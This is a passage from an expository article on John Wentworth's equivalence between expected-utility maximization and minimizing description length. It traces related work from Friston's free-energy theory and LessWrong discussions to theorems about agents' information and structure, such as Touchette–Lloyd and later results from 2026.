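| Leaving the umbrella | 2.007 | 0.971 | 1.036 | 1.036 |

An expected-utility maximizer takes the umbrella, while an agent that minimizes expected free energy leaves it at home to learn about the weather, even if it can't use the knowledge. As with the KL divergence, the scale factor α now matters, and the second agent takes the umbrella only once α exceeds about 3.4.

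Friston's theory contains Wentworth's formula, but its extra information term needs a separate justification. The usual argument is that an agent that minimizes free energy now should also minimize it in the future. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley examined this argument and found that the most natural extension of free energy to the future discourages exploration, and that subtracting the information gain from it gives Friston's version.

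Hafner and colleagues, who include Friston, minimize the KL divergence instead. This rewards all variety in what the agent observes, whether or not the agent learns from it, which is why the lottery has the lowest score in the last column. They say that an agent with nothing left to learn would, under active inference, settle on the most probable observation under its model, whereas their agent would keep sampling observations in proportion to their probability. They can recover expected reward exactly by including the agent's outcome distribution in the target, so that the entropy cancels. But then the target changes with every choice, while M2 stays fixed.

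They favour the KL divergence partly because every system has a distribution, but not every system has a utility function for which it is optimal. They acknowledge that this generality also lets one describe any system that has settled down by taking its actual behaviour as the target, and that such a description would not predict anything.

### An earlier statement on LessWrong

The equivalence had also appeared on LessWrong, in the 2018 comments on *God help us let's try to understand Friston on free energy*, a post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. Alexander had wondered what probability distribution could correspond to "maximize paperclips". Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that a utility function U corresponds to a distribution proportional to e^U, and that maximizing expected log-probability is the same as maximizing expected utility. In his example, each extra paperclip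 makes a world 10% more probable (0.14 bits), or twice as probable (1 bit) if the agent wants paperclips more strongly. Christiano said this strength determines how the agent trades paperclips off against other kinds of surprise, as α does in expected free energy.

The commenter vV_Vv objected that utilities don't determine this strength, and gave an apparent counterexample. State 0 has a utility of 0.001 and state 1 a utility of 0. Action A leads to state 0 with a probability of 99%, and action B with a probability of 50%. A has the higher expected utility, but vV_Vv calculated a cross-entropy of 2.31 for A and 0.69 for B, in natural-log units, which favours B.

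The calculation draws outcomes from the target and encodes them with a code for the action. Wentworth's formula draws outcomes from the action and encodes them with a code for the target, which favours A by about 0.0007 bits. vV_Vv noted that reversing the order would favour A, but said that inference doesn't normally work that way. Christiano conceded that his formulation favoured actions that generate a lot of entropy. The concession was unnecessary, because the expected log-probability he had described averages over the action's outcomes and so contains no bonus for entropy.

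### The Jeffrey–Bolker rotation

Adele Lopez saw a different precedent in the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, where an agent gives each event E a probability P(E) and a value V(E), which is the agent's expected utility if E happens. Abram Demski's *Probability is real and value is complex* plots each event as a point, with P(E) on the horizontal axis and Q(E) = P(E)V(E) on the vertical. The value of an event is then the slope of the line from the origin to its point. Rotating all the points by the same angle changes the probabilities and values, but keeps the values in the same order as long as every probability stays positive.

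Demski's example shows that the same preferences can fit two different sets of beliefs. A traveller can go left or right in one of two worlds, and all four combinations have a probability of 1/4. In Left World, going left is worth 1 and going right −1. In Right World, going left is worth −0.5 and going right 0.5. On average, left is worth 0.25 and right −0.25. Each combination can be plotted as a point, with its probability on one axis and its probability times its value on the other. Rotating these points by 30 degrees changes the averages to 0.97 and 0.29, so left is still better, but the probability of Right World if the traveller goes left rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

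Lopez thought Wentworth's post explained this rotation intuitively, as a way of reading beliefs as utilities and vice versa. Alex Mennen didn't see the connection, because calculating Q requires the agent's beliefs, whereas Wentworth turns utility into a distribution without using them.

Mennen is right about the mathematics. If the chance of rain falls from 0.6 to 0.3, Q changes for events such as getting wet, but M2 stays the same because it depends only on the utilities and α. A rotation also changes the agent's beliefs, while a new value of α doesn't change M1. The two cases resemble each other more loosely, in that preferences alone don't determine the probabilities that represent them.

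### Whose models are M1 and M2?

In active inference, the preferred distribution is part of the agent's own model of the world. Samuel Gershman found this odd in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019), because a person born into poverty may think they will very probably lack basic goods without wanting to. Lang raised a related puzzle in his review, asking why people don't sit in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens, if they only try to predict the world.

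Neither problem arises for Wentworth's target model, M2, because it doesn't predict anything. A dark room has a long description if M2 gives it a low probability, however predictable the room is.

Ladish had assumed that M2 was the optimizer's model of the world. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, which in the post's terms seemed to him to mean any M2, yet he expected advanced minds to arrive at similar models of the world. In the reply that described M1 as an observer's model, Wentworth added that M2 specifies what the world is being optimized toward and isn't the optimizer's model either. Two minds can therefore agree about how the world works and have different target models.

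Wentworth suggested that an optimizer's own model would matter when its choice has to depend on its surroundings. A person who must decide about the umbrella without knowing the weather can't get the description length below 1.807 bits. Someone who can tell whether it will rain, and takes the umbrella only when it will, ends up encumbered 60% of the time and free and dry the other 40%, which lowers the description length to 1.407 bits. Wentworth hypothesized that there is generally a limit to what an optimizer can achieve without such knowledge, and that the models it needs to get past it are the ones likely to converge.

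## Use in the search for theorems about agents, 2021 to 2026

Wentworth's guess about what an optimizer needs to know was part of a larger plan to use the equivalence to find theorems about agents. He hoped these would include information-theoretic versions of the *coherence theorems*, which are usually about bets. Suppose someone will pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, a banana for a cherry, and a cherry for an apple. A trader can repeat these swaps until the person runs out of pennies. Roughly, the theorems show that any strategy without such avoidable losses is equivalent to maximizing expected utility. In Wentworth's version, the wasted resource would be *negentropy*, the amount by which entropy falls short of its maximum, instead of money.

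A theorem about waste would have to compare the negentropy an agent uses up with the bits of description it saves. Codes seem suited to this comparison because they already express preferences in bits, but doubling α doubles the bits saved without changing the negentropy used.

### Selection theorems and distant targets

Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) defines selection theorems as results about the kind of agent that evolution, machine-learning training or a market will favour in a broad class of environments. For instance, Wentworth asked whether a general theorem about agents could explain why organisms that stay fixed in one place don't usually develop brains. A selection theorem needn't mention selection. Coherence theorems, for example, show only that other strategies do worse than expected-utility maximization, which is a reason to expect selection to remove those strategies.

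The equivalence alone can't distinguish agents from other things. If whatever a rock does has a utility of 1 and everything else has a utility of 0, the rock maximizes expected utility. It also achieves the shortest possible description under the corresponding code. To exclude such cases, Wentworth counted only *optimization at a distance*. In a graph of which events directly influence which others, two parts of the world are far apart when many layers of events lie between them. Someone planning a party acts now to influence an event days later, and the layers could be the states of the world at each moment in between. A rock in the corner of a room has little effect on the rest of the room.

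Adam Shimi had suggested to Wentworth that distance might matter, and Wentworth at first had an objection from *dynamic programming*, a method that works backwards from a goal to the value of each earlier step. Any utility function u over a distant outcome X yields a utility function over the agent's own actions:

$$u'(a)=E[u(X)\mid do(A=a)]$$

In the umbrella problem, taking the umbrella has a utility of 1 and leaving it has a utility of 0.8. With α equal to ln 2, the code lengths for these actions are 0.903 and 1.103 bits, which differ by the same 0.2 bits as before. So optimizing something far away is always equivalent to optimizing something nearby, and the distinction between them seems to disappear.

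Wentworth answered that every distant goal yields a utility function over actions, but not every such function comes from a distant goal. This answers the objection but, as Wentworth acknowledged, doesn't show that the new condition excludes anything. Shimi also thought that telling a rock from a human was the easy case. A clumsy agent may not look like an agent to someone who can't see how it works.

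Wentworth then proved a small theorem about how optimization changes with distance. The number of bits of optimization is the KL divergence between the distribution of what happens with the optimizer and a reference distribution of what would happen without it. If a marble is equally likely to be in any of a box's 16 slots, and shaking the box confines it to 4 of them, that is 2 bits. The theorem shows that this number can't increase from one layer to the next, so an optimizer has at most as much effect on a distant target as on its own outputs.

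One reader applied the theorem to a video game that accepts 10,000 binary inputs a second. In an hour, a player can't guarantee any event that random inputs would produce with probability below 2^−36,000,000. Another reader pointed out that the limit depends on the reference distribution, since the divergence can be arbitrarily large if the alternative to playing is pressing nothing. The theorem doesn't use the equivalence, because its second distribution describes the world without the optimizer rather than a target.

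### From behaviour to structure

Neither result shows what is inside an optimizer. In 2022, Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 to anyone who could precisely state and prove a theorem about an optimizer's internal structure before Wentworth did. The premise was that a system steers far-away parts of the world into a relatively small set of their possible states. The desired conclusion was that the system very probably contains a world model and a search process, with the probability approaching 1 as the system gets larger or optimizes more strongly. A disproof also qualified if it came with a proof of a well-motivated weaker claim. The bounty was to shrink to nothing over about a year.

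*Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (Wentworth, 2022) explains what would count as a solution to the problem. A search process takes in a goal, from a fairly broad range of goals, and returns a plan for achieving it, while a world model takes in observations and answers the search process's queries. Each component must exchange almost no information with the rest of the system except through these inputs and outputs. The mathematical setting must also be rich enough to represent everyday life, which rules out environments with no hidden state. After a reader noticed an omission, Wentworth added that the steering must be robust, as in Flint's definition of an optimizing system.

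He added that "behavior equivalence gets no credit", meaning that a theorem doesn't count if it shows only that a system acts as if it had a model or a utility function. He gave the standard coherence theorems as an example.

By this rule, the 2021 equivalence gets no credit either, because its formula depends only on the distribution of outcomes and the target model, both of which an observer supplies. Someone who works out the expected utility of carrying an umbrella and someone who carries one every day out of habit both get a description length of 1.807 bits. Wentworth used the equivalence for the other half of the problem, citing it as background on what it means to steer the world into a small set of states.

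Readers tried to find systems that steer without planning, such as a virus that makes a whole population cough. Others replied that the virus's effect isn't robust, because people develop immunity and invent vaccines. One commenter raised a more serious difficulty by describing a planning algorithm with no separate world model. At each step it samples many possible models, weights them by how well they fit the evidence, and adjusts the plan slightly for each. In the long run it should reach the same plan as an agent with an explicit model, but it never stores an overall picture of the world. If so, good behaviour alone can't imply the structure that Wentworth wants. The commenter suggested looking for a proof that the most efficient version of such an algorithm must separate modelling from planning.

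### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

A more modest aim is to show that successful optimization requires information about the world, however the system stores it. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd had proved a result of this kind in work on control systems published in 2000 and 2004. The world starts in a state S, a policy takes an action A, and the two together determine the outcome X, perhaps with some randomness. A *blind* policy chooses its action without regard to S, while a *sighted* one can respond to it. Earplugs reduce noise blindly, whereas noise-cancelling headphones measure the incoming sound and produce its inverse. The theorem is

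$$H(S)-H(X)\;\le\;\Delta H_{\text{blind}}^{\max}+I(S;A)$$

The left side is the reduction in entropy. The first term on the right is the largest reduction that any blind policy can achieve from any starting distribution. The second term is the mutual information between the starting state and the action. Each bit of entropy reduction beyond the blind maximum therefore requires at least one bit of information about the starting state.

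*Proof Explained* goes through the argument:

1. Consider only the occasions on which a sighted policy takes some particular action, a. On those occasions it does exactly what a blind policy that always takes a would do, starting from the distribution of S given a.
2. The entropy reduction on those occasions therefore can't exceed the blind maximum. Averaging over actions gives H(S|A) − H(X|A) ≤ ΔH_blind^max.
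3. H(S|A) equals H(S) − I(S;A), by the definition of mutual information, and H(X|A) is no greater than H(X). Substituting these gives the theorem.

In one of its examples, the state is a string of five binary digits and the policy enters a string of its own. If the two match, the outcome is 00000. Otherwise, the outcome is a random string other than 00000. No blind policy can reduce the entropy, so the blind maximum is zero. Another policy sees the first four digits and always guesses that the last is 1. If the starting string ends in 1 and is otherwise random, this policy removes all 4 bits of entropy. The theorem implies that it has at least 4 bits of information, and it has exactly 4.

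This example also shows why the blind policy is allowed to choose its starting distribution. From the same 16 equally likely strings, a blind policy does best by entering a string that can't match, which raises the entropy from 4 bits to 4.95. If this were the baseline, the theorem would limit the sighted policy to a reduction of 4 − 0.95 = 3.05 bits, but the sighted policy achieves 4.

When Alex Altair presented the theorem to LessWrong readers in December 2025, he used Wentworth's equivalence directly to explain why entropy matters. Maximizing expected utility combines reducing entropy with making the world look like a target model, so a theorem about entropy covers one of the two things optimizers do.

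The Good Regulator theorem, an older result, also measures success by low entropy. A commenter had pointed out that low entropy alone doesn't make an outcome good. If a street tends to fill with garbage, a regulator can make the outcome predictable by doing nothing. Wentworth replied that one can turn utility into entropy by shifting the utility U so that it is always negative, then generating a list of coin flips with −U bits of entropy. He said that minimizing the list's entropy would then maximize expected utility.

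The construction represents a utility U as a list of −U fair coin flips. Maximizing expected utility minimizes the list's average entropy once U is known, but not necessarily its total entropy, which Wentworth's reply specified. For example, a guaranteed utility of −2 gives a list of two flips, with 2 bits of entropy. An even gamble between 0 and −3 has a higher expected utility, −1.5, but its list has 2.5 bits of total entropy because the number of flips, zero or three, is also uncertain. The construction is separate from the 2021 equivalence and has no target model.

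### Replacing entropy with description length

Putting description length into the theorem is the obvious next step, since it would turn a result about entropy into one about expected utility. *Proof Explained* listed an expected-utility version as future work. A commenter on Altair's presentation tried it and found that the mutual information disappears.

The first two steps of the proof still work. But description length is an average of fixed code lengths, so averaging it over the policy's actions gives back the original description length. Averaging entropy the same way leaves a difference of I(S;A), which is where the information term comes from. The new theorem shows only that a sighted policy can't save more bits than the best blind policy with the best starting distribution.

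A one-bit lock illustrates the problem. The lock starts shut, and its code is equally likely to be 0 or 1. It opens if the right digit is entered and otherwise stays shut. Utility is 1 if the lock is open and 0 if it is shut, whatever the code.

| Policy | Code of the lock | Chance of opening | Bits saved, α = ln 2 | Bits saved, α = 10 ln 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the code and enters it | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
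| Always enters 0 | 0 or 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Always enters 0 | Always 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The blind policy in the last row opens the lock every time because it can choose the code under the baseline. It saves as many bits as the sighted policy, so the theorem is true but implies nothing about what information the sighted policy has.

Using the same starting distribution for both policies doesn't help. Seeing the code provides one bit of information, which saves an extra 0.5 or 5 bits of description, depending on α. Wentworth once asked how many bits of optimization one bit of observation can unlock, using a password as an example. Measured by description length, the number has no upper limit, because α can be arbitrarily large.

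To open this lock with probability s, where s is at least 1/2, a policy still needs at least 1 − H(s) bits of information, where H(s) is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability s. Opening it three times in four therefore takes at least about 0.19 bits. But this formula is specific to the lock. Another commenter, who had run into the same problem, couldn't find a general way to express how information helps to maximize expected utility.

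### A theorem about goals

In 2026, a research fellow at Dovetail Research, where Altair also works, proved a version for agents that try to match a goal distribution. The fellow gave the equivalence as part of the motivation. All the variables have finitely many values, and both the policy and the environment may be random. For each starting state s, let G be the goal distribution and P(X|s) the distribution of outcomes that the policy produces. The policy's loss is the average over starting states of

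$$D_{KL}\big(G\,\|\,P(X|s)\big)$$

The comparison is with a *blurred* version of the same policy, which takes each action as often as before but ignores the starting state. In the simplest case, the theorem has the form

$$I(S;A)\;\ge\;\text{loss when blurred}-\text{loss}-C\sqrt{\text{loss}}$$

where C depends on how the starting states are distributed. The last term vanishes for a policy that matches the goal exactly. One can replace the blurred policy's loss with the lowest loss of any blind policy, which gives a weaker bound that applies to every policy with the same loss. The general theorem also allows the baseline policy to see some of the available information, and then measures only the information beyond that. If some action can produce each outcome that the goal requires, a simple iterative procedure finds the lowest baseline loss.

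This avoids the problem with the one-bit lock. Suppose the goal is an open lock, and no policy can affect what the code is. A policy that enters the correct code has a loss of zero. Its blurred version enters 0 and 1 equally often, so it opens the lock half the time whatever the code, and its loss is 1 bit. The theorem therefore correctly requires 1 bit of information.

The fellow's example is a person whose task is to go out dressed for the weather, but who can also stay at home. Staying at home makes failure certain, so it removes all the entropy without any knowledge of the weather. Because this option exists, the Touchette–Lloyd theorem does not imply that someone who always dresses correctly needs information about the weather, while the new theorem does.

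But the new loss is computed by drawing outcomes from the goal and encoding them with a code for what the policy does, as vV_Vv had done in 2018, so it is neither description length nor the KL term in Wentworth's decomposition. The theorem avoids triviality because this loss measures something other than expected utility. Always entering 0 opens the lock as often as entering random digits, so the two policies have the same expected utility, but always entering 0 has an infinite loss because it never opens a lock whose code is 1. If the goal is M2 with any finite α, it gives the lock some chance of staying shut, so a policy that always opens the lock also has an infinite loss.

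A related quantity, the *do-divergence*, is the KL divergence from a policy's outcome distribution to the one that would result if its actions kept their frequencies but no longer depended on the state. It can't exceed the mutual information between state and action. For the lock, both are 1 bit. Like the equivalence, the do-divergence measures optimization in bits, but it has no utility function or target model.

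### Information in policies and in memory

Altair has also studied what a policy reveals about how an environment responds to actions, as opposed to its current state. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider an agent that can see which of n states it is in and has m actions available in each. A policy assigns one action to each state, so there are mⁿ policies. If every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely beforehand, each policy is best in an equal share of environments. Learning which policy is best therefore provides exactly n log₂ m bits about the environment, or 3 bits for three states and two actions.

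The number measures what an observer could infer from the policy. It is the same for any non-constant reward function, so it has no equivalent of the arbitrary α. The proof doesn't use the 2021 equivalence. It also doesn't show how the agent stores anything, and it assumes no hidden state, so the result wouldn't solve the agent-like structure problem as Wentworth posed it.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) takes the idea of a selection theorem from Wentworth but doesn't use the equivalence. Nayebi considers an agent that can't see the full state of the world and must bet on whether some event will follow a given series of actions. Suppose the event has a probability of 3/4 after one history and 1/4 after another. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the two must bet the same way after both, and on average its chance of winning is at least a third below the best possible.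 An agent that does well on average across many such bets must therefore have a memory that distinguishes the histories.

This comes closer to what Wentworth asked for, because it allows hidden state and limits what the agent's memory can be like. But the distinctions could be anywhere in the agent, in any form, and mixed with everything else it does. Nayebi also shows that simple bets of this kind reveal which outcome the agent considers more likely, but not what probability it assigns. Recovering the probability requires having the agent choose between a bet on the event and lotteries with a range of known odds. Even then, the theorem does not require a search process.
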